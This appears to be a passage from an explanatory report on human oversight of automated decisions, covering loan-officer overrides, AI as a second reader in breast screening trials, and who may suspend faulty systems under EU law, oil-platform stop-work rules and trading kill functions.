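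The OCC's 1997 guidance told examiners to focus on discrimination in overrides. They could take applicants from one group whom officers had approved below the cut-off, find refused applicants from a protected group with similar scores, and ask whether the refused applicants were equally well qualified. They could do the reverse with high-side overrides, where officers refuse applicants who score above the cut-off. Suppose officers override the cut-off for 12% of men who score 190 to 199 but only 6% of women in the same range. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the men may have offered more collateral. But if equally good collateral led to an override for men and not for women, the lender would have a serious problem.

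Recent research shows how such gaps could arise. At the Chinese lender, officers' decisions about borrowers from their own province were less profitable, which suggests they gave those borrowers better terms than the facts justified. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also overrode a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Neither study measures how often overrides discriminate in ordinary consumer lending.

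Even honest use of soft information can put some groups at a disadvantage. Family support and referrals were both associated with better decisions in China, but an applicant who has poor relatives or has just moved to the country may have neither. A lender should therefore compare both the number of overrides and the reasons for them across groups.

### When an override is informative

A count of overrides doesn't show the officers' reasons or incentives. Suppose a lender has a cut-off of 200, and two officers each approve an applicant who scored 195. The first officer has a fixed salary and writes that the applicant signed a two-year supply contract on Monday, with a copy in the file. The second officer is two loans short of a bonus and writes that the applicant seems trustworthy.

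The first override is much more likely to be informative because it rests on a relevant fact that the model lacks, someone else can check that fact, and the officer gains nothing by approving the loan. The second officer may still be right, since an impression from a long interview can be informative. But the lender can't tell whether the officer acted on that impression or on the wish for a bonus, and would learn little even if the borrower repaid.

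Overrides are also more likely to be informative when the model has little data about the borrower, as with the opaque firms in the trade-credit experiment, and when the officer has enough time to ask questions. A model with 20,000 variables may already account for what the officer noticed, so the officer needs to see which facts it used.

A single good override is evidence about one borrower, but a lender can use hundreds with the same written reason to improve its model. If officers often cite new supply contracts, and those borrowers default less than their scores predict, the lender can add such contracts to the application form and the score. Officers must then stop overriding for that reason, or they will count the same contract twice.

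## Who reads and who arbitrates when AI replaces one reader in breast screening?

When AI replaces one of the two readers of a mammogram, a person still does the other reading, and people arbitrate any disagreements. In a large British study of this arrangement, the arbitrators overruled most of the AI's false alarms. They also cleared most of the women the AI had flagged whose cancer was found only later.

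Screening programmes can learn more from their decisions than lenders can, because they can follow both the women they clear and those they call back.

### Double reading and arbitration

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. The process after that varies a little between centres, as *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* explains, but the main steps are the same.

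1. A first reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines the images and decides whether to *recall* the woman for more tests or clear her.
2. A second reader makes the same decision. At some centres the second reader can see what the first one decided.
3. If both clear the woman, she gets a normal result.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.
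5. The arbiters look at the images again, along with the readers' notes, and make the final decision.

Two readers catch cancers that one would miss, but they also produce two sets of false alarms, which arbitration is meant to remove. Even so, about one in four cancers among screened women are *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms before the next mammogram.

In Sweden, two radiologists hold a "consensus discussion" of any case that either reader has flagged. In Germany, the consensus conference includes at least the two readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

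### Where the AI can go

As a *second reader*, the AI replaces one person, and cases where it disagrees with the remaining reader go to arbitration. As a *sorting tool*, it scores each mammogram to determine whether one or two people will read it. As an *additional reader*, it leaves both people in place and can only add cases for arbitration. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a programme that sent every mammogram with the AI's top risk score to the consensus meeting, regardless of the two radiologists' assessments.

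A service can also use AI both to replace the second reader and as an extra safeguard. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that this was the best of 17 arrangements tested.

### How British arbiters handled the AI's recalls

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. Several of the researchers work for Google. The team excluded the 8.7% of women whose images the AI couldn't handle, for example because they had breast implants, and a few more whose records were incomplete.

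For each remaining woman, the researchers paired the original first reader's decision once with the original second reader's decision and once with the AI's. Arbitration was needed for 3,449 cases with two human readers and 5,283 with a human reader and the AI. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated all 8,732. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms before they saw the previous readers' opinions and the AI's marks. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

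The researchers then checked which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows the share of each group that at least one reader flagged and the share that the full process recalled.

| | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
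| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Overall, the process with AI recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Both figures look low because they include cancers diagnosed up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible at the time. The study tested whether the process with AI was more than five percentage points worse, and found that it was not. That margin is generous for women without cancer, since it would allow 500 extra needless recalls per 10,000 women, but the process with AI recalled slightly fewer of them.

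The arbiters deserve much of the credit for that. They reviewed 3,124 of the AI's recalls of women without cancer and rejected 2,307 (74%).

They also rejected 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had originally been found at screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI alone must have flagged these women, but at the other centre the first reader may have flagged some of them too.

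News reports that this AI catches a quarter of missed breast cancers therefore need a qualification. The figure describes interval cancers that the AI flagged on its own, before any arbiter could reject its findings. It comes from a companion study, which *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) summarises for Google.

The arbiters had some good reasons to reject them. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer but also something harmless. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and these rejections look most like plain mistakes by the arbiters.

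Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbiters. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one available, compared with about half of all cases that reached arbitration with AI. An arbiter who sees no change since the last mammogram may feel reassured, and may also know that the AI did not analyse the earlier one. The AI showed its marks without a score or a reason, so arbiters had little to weigh against their own impression.

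If arbiters had accepted all 2,400 recalls they rejected, they would have recalled 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, or about 25 needless recalls for each cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an earlier diagnosis helps and how much a needless recall harms. The better aim is to help arbiters recognise the 93 women with cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence in each mark, letting the AI use earlier mammograms, and telling readers which of its past findings turned out to be cancer.

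The study can't show how first readers would behave if they knew that AI would check their work, because their decisions dated from before the AI. Some may read less carefully. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before, so arbiters might also treat its findings differently with more experience.

### What a Swedish panel did with cases that only the AI flagged

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in which the AI affected real patients. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case and could see the AI's score and marks. This design let the researchers work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

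| Initial readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI sent 21% more cases to discussion, but the panel recalled fewer women and found slightly more cancers. Adding AI to both radiologists found the most cancers, but it didn't reduce the number of readings they had to do and required 46% more discussions.

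*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, shows how much the panel's decision depended on which reader, human or AI, had flagged the mammogram.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
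| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Among the few AI-flagged women it did recall, a high share had cancer, which we should partly expect because a strict panel recalls only the most suspicious cases. But strictness can't explain why the panel found more cancers in total among the cases flagged only by the AI (19 in 1,886) than among a similar number flagged by only one radiologist (9).

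The panel seems to have trusted colleagues too much and the AI too little, but there are other explanations. The panel knew that two radiologists had cleared every case flagged only by the AI, which is evidence against cancer. In a service where AI replaces one reader, only one person would have cleared such a case. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the signs in these images may be less obvious to a radiologist.

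These figures don't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI-only cases the panel dismissed. The researchers planned to count the interval cancers later. The London study already has such a follow-up, and its 93 dismissed cases make it likely that the Stockholm panel missed some cancers too.

### Sorting mammograms before anyone reads them

MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southern Sweden, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

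Readers could see the risk score from the start, but they displayed the AI's marks only after reading the images themselves. They could then refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
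| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always good. A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would be better evidence that screening had found dangerous cancers sooner.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which are encouraging but don't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have reduced these cancers by about a third or raised them by almost a fifth. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and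 it narrowly did so.

In MASAI, most of the responsibility fell on the single reader. A radiologist who sees a low score knows that the AI found little and that no colleague will check the mammogram. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers followed most of the deliberately wrong advice. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in screening, so a service with newer staff might not get the same results.

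### Staffing a service for 10,000 women

If a service screens 10,000 women and replaces the second reader with AI, then at the London study's exclusion rate, 870 of them would still need two human readers. The service would save 9,130 human readings.

The number of extra arbitrations depends on each centre's rules for arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, AI raised the arbitration rate from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the centre that arbitrated every recall, the rate rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

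Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. If a reading takes two minutes, an arbitration then takes ten minutes of staff time, or five minutes for each of two arbiters. (The two minutes are for illustration.)

| | Disagreements only: two people | Disagreements only: person and AI | All recalls: two people | All recalls: person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
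| Readings by people | 20,000 | 10,870 | 20,000 | 10,870 |
| Arbitrations | 390 | 892 | 1,130 | 1,358 |
| Hours of reading | 667 | 362 | 667 | 362 |
| Hours of arbitration | 65 | 149 | 188 | 226 |
| Total hours | 732 | 511 | 855 | 589 |

The service saves about 30% of its staff time under either rule. Warren and colleagues report larger savings, of 36% and 44%. These figures match the net time saved as a share of the time spent on first and second readings alone. The percentage is smaller if the starting total also includes time spent on arbitration and on women whose images the AI can't read.

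The AI would save time even if an arbitration took much longer than a reading. It replaces 9,130 readings and adds 502 arbitrations under the first rule or 228 under the second. To cancel the saving, each arbitration would have to take as long as about 18 readings under the first rule, or about 40 under the second.

But if radiographers do many of the second readings and only senior radiologists arbitrate, the AI mainly saves radiographers' time and gives senior radiologists more work. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitration rises from 65 hours to 149. A service short of senior radiologists could therefore save hundreds of hours overall and still have a longer queue for final decisions.

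Under the general staffing formula, with 5.5 productive hours a day, 80% utilisation and 220 working days a year, the hours saved equal about a quarter of a full-time post. Scaled up to the 2.1 million women the UK screens each year, the saving would be roughly 50 to 60 posts. That is useful, but it won't end the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists, which Warren and colleagues put at 30% of the number needed.

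The designs differ much more in the arbitration they create than in the readings they save.

| Study and role of the AI | Readings saved per 10,000 women | Extra arbitrations per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, second reader, disagreements only | 9,130 | 502 |
| Warren and colleagues, second reader, all recalls | 9,130 | 228 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, second reader | 10,000 | 156 |
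| ScreenTrustCAD, additional reader | 0 | 342 |
| MASAI, sorting tool | 9,200 | 12 |

The last figure comes from DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*, which reports only 65 more consensus meetings in the whole AI group. In MASAI, a radiologist looked at the AI's findings first and could dismiss a false alarm alone, so the AI couldn't send a case to a meeting by itself. When AI acts as a second reader instead, each of its disagreements with the first reader takes up two more people's time.

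MASAI's design therefore takes less of senior staff's time, but its readers are less independent of the AI. A single radiologist can also dismiss a real cancer without anyone else seeing it, except among the highest-risk tenth.

A service can reduce arbitrations by setting the AI to flag fewer cases, at the risk of missing more cancers. It also has to keep checking that setting. Xi and Golden describe a live technical test at 12 NHS sites, where current images differed from the older ones used to prepare the system. A setting that produces 892 arbitrations on old images may produce many more on new ones.

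### Choosing the arbiters

In London and Stockholm, the arbiters were largely whichever readers were available, and in Stockholm they could include someone who had already read the case. This is convenient, but it becomes a problem when AI is the second reader, because the only person who has already read the mammogram may defend their own decision in the discussion while nobody defends the AI's.

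Arbitration would be fairer with two arbiters who have not seen the case. Each should record a view before they talk, especially if one is much more senior, because the junior arbiter may defer to the senior one. The German model, in which both readers and a head radiologist arbitrate, would need changing for the same reason. If AI replaced the second reader, the original reader would be left to discuss the case alone with their boss.

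Arbiters don't all have to be radiologists. Four of the 22 in London were consultant radiographers, and the two centres performed similarly after arbitration, although the study did not compare the professions. The job calls for experience, because only about one in 15 of the arbitrated cases involved cancer and the normal mammograms that were easiest to read never reached arbitration.

But experience didn't stop the arbiters from dismissing the 93 cancers. The London arbiters had 13.5 years' experience on average and had practised on 100 mammograms, with the AI's decision and the correct answer shown for each. A service should therefore follow up the AI recalls that its arbiters reject and show them the results. It shouldn't be quick to rank arbiters by those results, because 93 dismissed cancers spread over 22 arbiters working in pairs come to only eight or nine each.

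### Should arbiters know which reader was the AI?

The Stockholm results are the best argument for hiding from the panel whether an alarm came from AI. If a panel recalls far fewer women when the alarm comes from AI, and those alarms lead to more cancers being found, the label may be doing harm. Radiologists in an earlier experiment also rated the same advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI.

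The label can also help arbiters, because AI and people make different mistakes. More than half of the London arbiters who answered a survey said the AI was unreliable with calcifications (small calcium deposits), and the same number mentioned cases with earlier mammograms. An arbiter who knows that the AI ignored an earlier mammogram can check whether a suspicious spot has been there for years. Without the label, the arbiter may assume that the reader already checked.

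Hiding the label would also be difficult. Warren and colleagues couldn't hide it, because the AI drew boxes on the images while the human readers wrote notes and sketched on diagrams. A service would have to convert both into the same kind of mark.

A reasonable compromise is to show arbiters unlabelled marks, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal which reader made the marks. An arbiter who changes from "recall" to "clear" on learning that the AI flagged the case would have to give a reason, such as an unchanged earlier mammogram. None of these studies tested this approach, but a programme could do so by hiding the label in a random half of arbitrations and comparing the number of cancers missed in each half.

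### Keeping up reading volumes

Readers need regular practice, and AI reduces it. British radiologists in the programme must each read roughly 5,000 mammograms a year, according to Blockchain.News' *Google AI Catches 25% of Missed Breast Cancers in NHS Trial*. The London arbiters read between 2,300 and 15,000 a year. In MASAI, 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000, and two read fewer than 3,500.

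With two human readers, the imaginary service has 20,000 readings a year, enough for four people at 5,000 each. With AI it has 10,870, enough for two. But if one person reads a mammogram and two others arbitrate it, the service needs at least three people. Small services would have to share staff with neighbouring services or accept fewer readings per person.

Readers who examine fewer mammograms see fewer cancers. In the London study, the process with two human readers recalled 7.6 women with cancer per 1,000. At that rate, a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 38 such women. If all four readers stayed and divided the 10,870 readings equally, each would see about 21.

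Arbitration can replace part of that experience. Each of the service's 892 arbitrations needs two people, so each of its four readers would take part in 446. These cases contain a much higher share of cancers, but they are also unusually difficult, so they give little practice at reading ordinary mammograms quickly and accurately. A programme that counts them towards the minimum should probably count them separately. It could make up the rest with old mammograms that have known outcomes.

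AI also makes it harder to notice a reader who is getting worse. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, surveyed 49 British units and recommended that second readers work without seeing the first reader's decision, because this shows each reader's performance most clearly. If AI does all the second readings, a service can compare its readers only with the AI. A reader who copied the AI would look excellent, so the service should keep two human readers for a random sample of mammograms.

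### Who answers for a missed cancer?

ScreenTrustCAD raises the question of who would be medically responsible if AI read alone, with no doctor looking at most mammograms. Neither it nor the other studies settle this. When AI replaces only one reader, responsibility should depend on how the process failed.

If the first reader and the AI both clear a woman with cancer, both have made a mistake. The programme chose the AI, so it should have to show that its choice was sound and that it kept checking the system. Blaming the reader for both mistakes would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

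Arbiters are more exposed to blame when they reject an AI recall and the woman turns out to have cancer. The file shows the AI's mark and their decision to dismiss it, and mock jurors harshly judge radiologists who miss what an AI caught. The London figures would help such an arbiter, because 96% of the 2,400 AI recalls that arbiters rejected involved women who were not diagnosed with cancer in the following years. A short note of the reason for the rejection, such as "unchanged since 2023", would help more.

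In a design like MASAI's, only one person reads a mammogram that the AI gives a low score, and that reader may miss a cancer. The reader is responsible for reading carefully, but not for the lack of a second reader. The programme decided in advance to use one reader for all women with low scores, because it expected the process as a whole to work better. If the process works as well as it did in MASAI, that decision is defensible, even though some of those women will have cancers that a second reader would have found.

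### Where national programmes stand

Sweden has gone furthest towards routine use. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started AI-supported screening. In Germany, 12 screening sites were using an AI system between 2021 and 2023. After MASAI's final results, a European expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of mammography.

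Gommers has said that MASAI does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

Britain is still testing AI in breast screening. Times Higher Education reports that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, does not recommend AI for the NHS programme. In late November 2026, a trial called EDITH began recruiting in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites. It will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers and will include nearly 700,000 women, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

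At least one radiologist will read every mammogram in the trial. In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) reports that the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current method. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

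EDITH will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). British women wait three years between mammograms, so a full count of interval cancers among the last women to join would not be possible until about 2032.

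## Who can suspend a whole system?

A reviewer who overrides a wrong output fixes one case, but the fault behind it can go on producing more errors until someone repairs or suspends the system. EU law will require organisations to suspend some dangerous systems, but it doesn't specify who inside the organisation may give the order. The rules for American oil platforms and European trading firms are more specific.

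### Why overrides can't cure a systematic fault

Suppose a lender's software starts treating weekly wages as monthly ones, so people paid weekly appear to earn less than a quarter of their real income. The lender's 40 reviewers each check 50 cases a day. The fault causes 100 wrong refusals a day, or 2,000 over 20 working days.

Each reviewer sees 50 of those refusals among 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors will correct about one a day, and may assume each is a typing mistake. After 20 days the team has corrected 800 refusals and let 1,200 stand.

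Pooling override records would reveal the fault much sooner. Suppose each reviewer normally corrects a wrong income about once a week, so one correction on a given day is not unusual. Across the team, the fault raises the daily total from 8 to 48. If ordinary mistakes occur independently, the team would reach 20 corrections by chance on only about one day in 4,000. An alarm set at 20 would almost certainly go off on the first day of the fault and would give a false alarm about once in 15 years. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more common than that. Sorting the overrides by type of applicant would then show that nearly all the extra ones concern people paid weekly.

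This works only if reviewers notice the errors, record them, and choose their reason from a short list that software can count. The Polish counsellors hardly ever used the override, so their pooled records would have contained very little.

### Seven years of faulty risk scores

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. In 2018 it began using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, according to Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the justice ministry's answers to parliamentary questions. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a press release from the justice inspectorate, reports that the algorithm contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of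 recommendations contained a wrong risk assessment. It told the service to fix the algorithm quickly or suspend it.

By then the service had already paused OxRec. In a letter of 19 December 2025, the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2025) linked the pause to the inspectorate's findings. It also reported the service's view that the scores were never decisive, because officers formed their own judgement and used the algorithm as a "mirror" to test that judgement.

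If that is right, every officer was free to set aside a wrong score, yet the faulty algorithm stayed in use for about seven years. An officer who disagreed with a score couldn't easily tell whether the score or their own judgment was wrong, and had to wait to learn whether the person reoffended.

Outsiders also prompted a suspension in Sweden. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the social insurance agency stopped using a model that flagged people for fraud investigations after journalists and the data protection authority examined it. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) identified 61 occasions when projects of this kind were cancelled or paused in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States.

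### What EU law requires

| Rule | Who must act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider must enable overseers to halt the system | Whether overseers need a manager's permission |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk | Who decides, and when use may resume |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(3) | The platform must prevent a repeat, if appropriate by changing or discontinuing the system | Who decides that discontinuation is appropriate |

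Article 14(4)(e) covers the stop button. The "necessary" authority in Article 26(2) should include permission to use it, but a deployer could argue that the power to override single outputs is enough.

Under Article 26(5), which the European Commission reproduces on its page about deployers, a deployer must suspend a system if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer doesn't need proof of the risk, which Article 79 defines as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and take all these steps "without undue delay".

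Forty reviewers may together have plenty of evidence of a fault without anyone in charge knowing. Once the lender pools their records, it can hardly deny that it has reason to act, so a careless deployer might choose not to pool them. The duty to monitor the system, also in Article 26(5), should discourage this. Banks can meet that duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but this exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank probably still has to suspend a dangerous system.

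Article 26(8) sets a stopping rule that requires little judgement. A public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is not registered in the EU database as required.

These duties have not started yet and may not cover every faulty tool. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to examine whether classical statistical models count as AI under the Act. If such models don't, a deployer could discover swapped formulas and have no duty under Article 26(5) to stop using the tool.

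The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives overseers authority to override automated decisions, but leaves the platform to decide whether to discontinue the system. An overseer who recommends discontinuing it is probably still protected from dismissal, since evaluating the system's effects is part of the job. Platforms must send information on their evaluations to workers' representatives, who can then press a platform to act if it ignores its own findings.

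### Oil platforms where anyone may stop the work

On oil and gas platforms in US federal waters, any worker may stop a job that poses an imminent danger. Section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to give all personnel the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or refuse a task in these cases. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

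Anyone who receives a stop order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no imminent danger, and someone must record that decision in writing. Operators must make sure everyone knows who holds this authority, even when it passes to someone else. They must also teach new staff the procedure and review it at every safety meeting.

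The rule dates from 2013 and is still in force. Regulators amended nearby sections on safety audits in June 2026 but did not change the rule, and the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* page still lists the whole subpart.

A junior worker can stop the work under this procedure without first persuading a superior, which avoids much of the difficulty of speaking up. But the procedure depends on one person being able to see the danger. A wrongly refused loan rarely threatens anyone's life, and a pattern of wrong refusals may be visible only in pooled records. A lender that copied the rule would need a different trigger and would have to show reviewers the team's figures. We also can't learn from the regulation how often workers feel able to use their power.

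### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

A faulty trading algorithm can do great damage in seconds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet gone through. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm without stopping the rest.

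ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that one decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them, though firms don't need a single button for everything.

The firm decides who has access to the kill function, within limits. Compliance staff must have either direct access to it or constant contact with someone who does. The firm must also employ enough people who understand its algorithms. It must give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge traders, similar to the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors ask for. Staff who monitor trading must receive alerts within five seconds. The firm must test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

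A trading system must shut down automatically if an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, and it must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm also needs a policy on using the kill function and a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown. It must test these arrangements every year.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks and can't cancel them itself, or after the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

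The trading rules still apply. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing to help national supervisors enforce the existing requirements, including for trading systems that use AI. Britain kept its own version of the rules after leaving the EU.

A kill function can't undo completed trades. Similarly, suspending the lender's software would prevent new wrong refusals but wouldn't reverse the earlier 1,200. The lender would have to find those applicants and reconsider their applications, so it needs a record of which version of the software handled each case.

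### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use software called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who may have it. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the alerts there and at three other health systems.

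| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. A nurse would notice a busier shift but would need the pooled figures to see the size of the change.

The model may have been as accurate as before. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. But even an accurate system can become unmanageable if staff can't respond to everything it flags, so the volume of alerts is a useful trigger in its own right.

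Wong and colleagues don't name the person or group that ordered the pause. One of them, Karandeep Singh, argues in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals need "clinical AI governance" to guide them in real time. A standing committee of clinicians and technical staff could do this if it can act between meetings, since one that acted only at quarterly meetings might have missed the first wave of the pandemic.

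Muting alerts for individual patients can be worse than pausing the whole system, even though it seems gentler. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a later version of the Epic model. When the researchers simulated muting, the chance that the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't fell to 53%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, and muting their alerts at that point hides the later, correct ones. Staff may also believe that the software is still monitoring a muted patient, whereas during a full pause they know that the alerts are off and can watch for sepsis themselves.

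### Grading without exams in England

When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was used. The education secretary and Ofqual itself held that power. The secretary cancelled the exams on 18 March and, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament, issued a direction on 31 March about how to calculate the grades. Ofqual's chair later accepted that the regulator could have refused (Ofqual, 2020).

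Ofqual knew about two weaknesses in advance. The algorithm could give unfairly low grades to bright students at schools with poor past results, a problem Ofqual estimated had affected about 0.2% of grades. It also couldn't standardise very small classes, so their grades were higher on average than they otherwise would have been. This especially benefited private schools. Ofqual relied on appeals to correct the first problem and found no solution to the second.

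An appeal works much like an override, because it corrects one grade and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Appeals might have been adequate for 0.2% of grades, but The Guardian reports that the algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' grades for A-levels, the exams used for university admission. Many students objected to the method itself. Ofqual withdrew the grades within days, but they had already disrupted university admissions.

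A technical trigger would not have prevented this, because the algorithm was working "exactly as we had intended". A veto for the advisory group would have helped only if its members had wanted to use it, and 89% of those who answered Ofqual's consultation had supported the aims of the approach. A trial run that showed some students their grades and the reasons for them before the grades became final might have revealed the objection earlier.

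### Triggers and the cost of a needless stop

An organisation can set some triggers before it starts using a system, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. The lender's triggers could be 20 income corrections in a day, a sudden change in the refusal rate, or too many errors in a random sample of accepted outputs. The sample matters because override records omit every error that reviewers miss.

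The Federal Reserve and other American bank supervisors suggest that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that keeps missing the performance thresholds the bank has set for it. They also mention "overlays", which are corrections added to a model's output. Their suggestions don't include suspension, so a bank has to decide for itself when a model is too faulty to keep running during repairs.

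Stopping a system that works also does harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. If 140 of 1,000 patients would die without alerts, a 19% reduction would save about 27 lives. The finding is an association across many alert systems, so it doesn't show how many lives Michigan's alerts saved, if any.

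Evidence of a fault is also often disputed. Essex Police in England paused live facial recognition after a study found racial bias. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that a separate study of the same technology found a difference that was not statistically significant, and that experts thought new settings might solve the problem.

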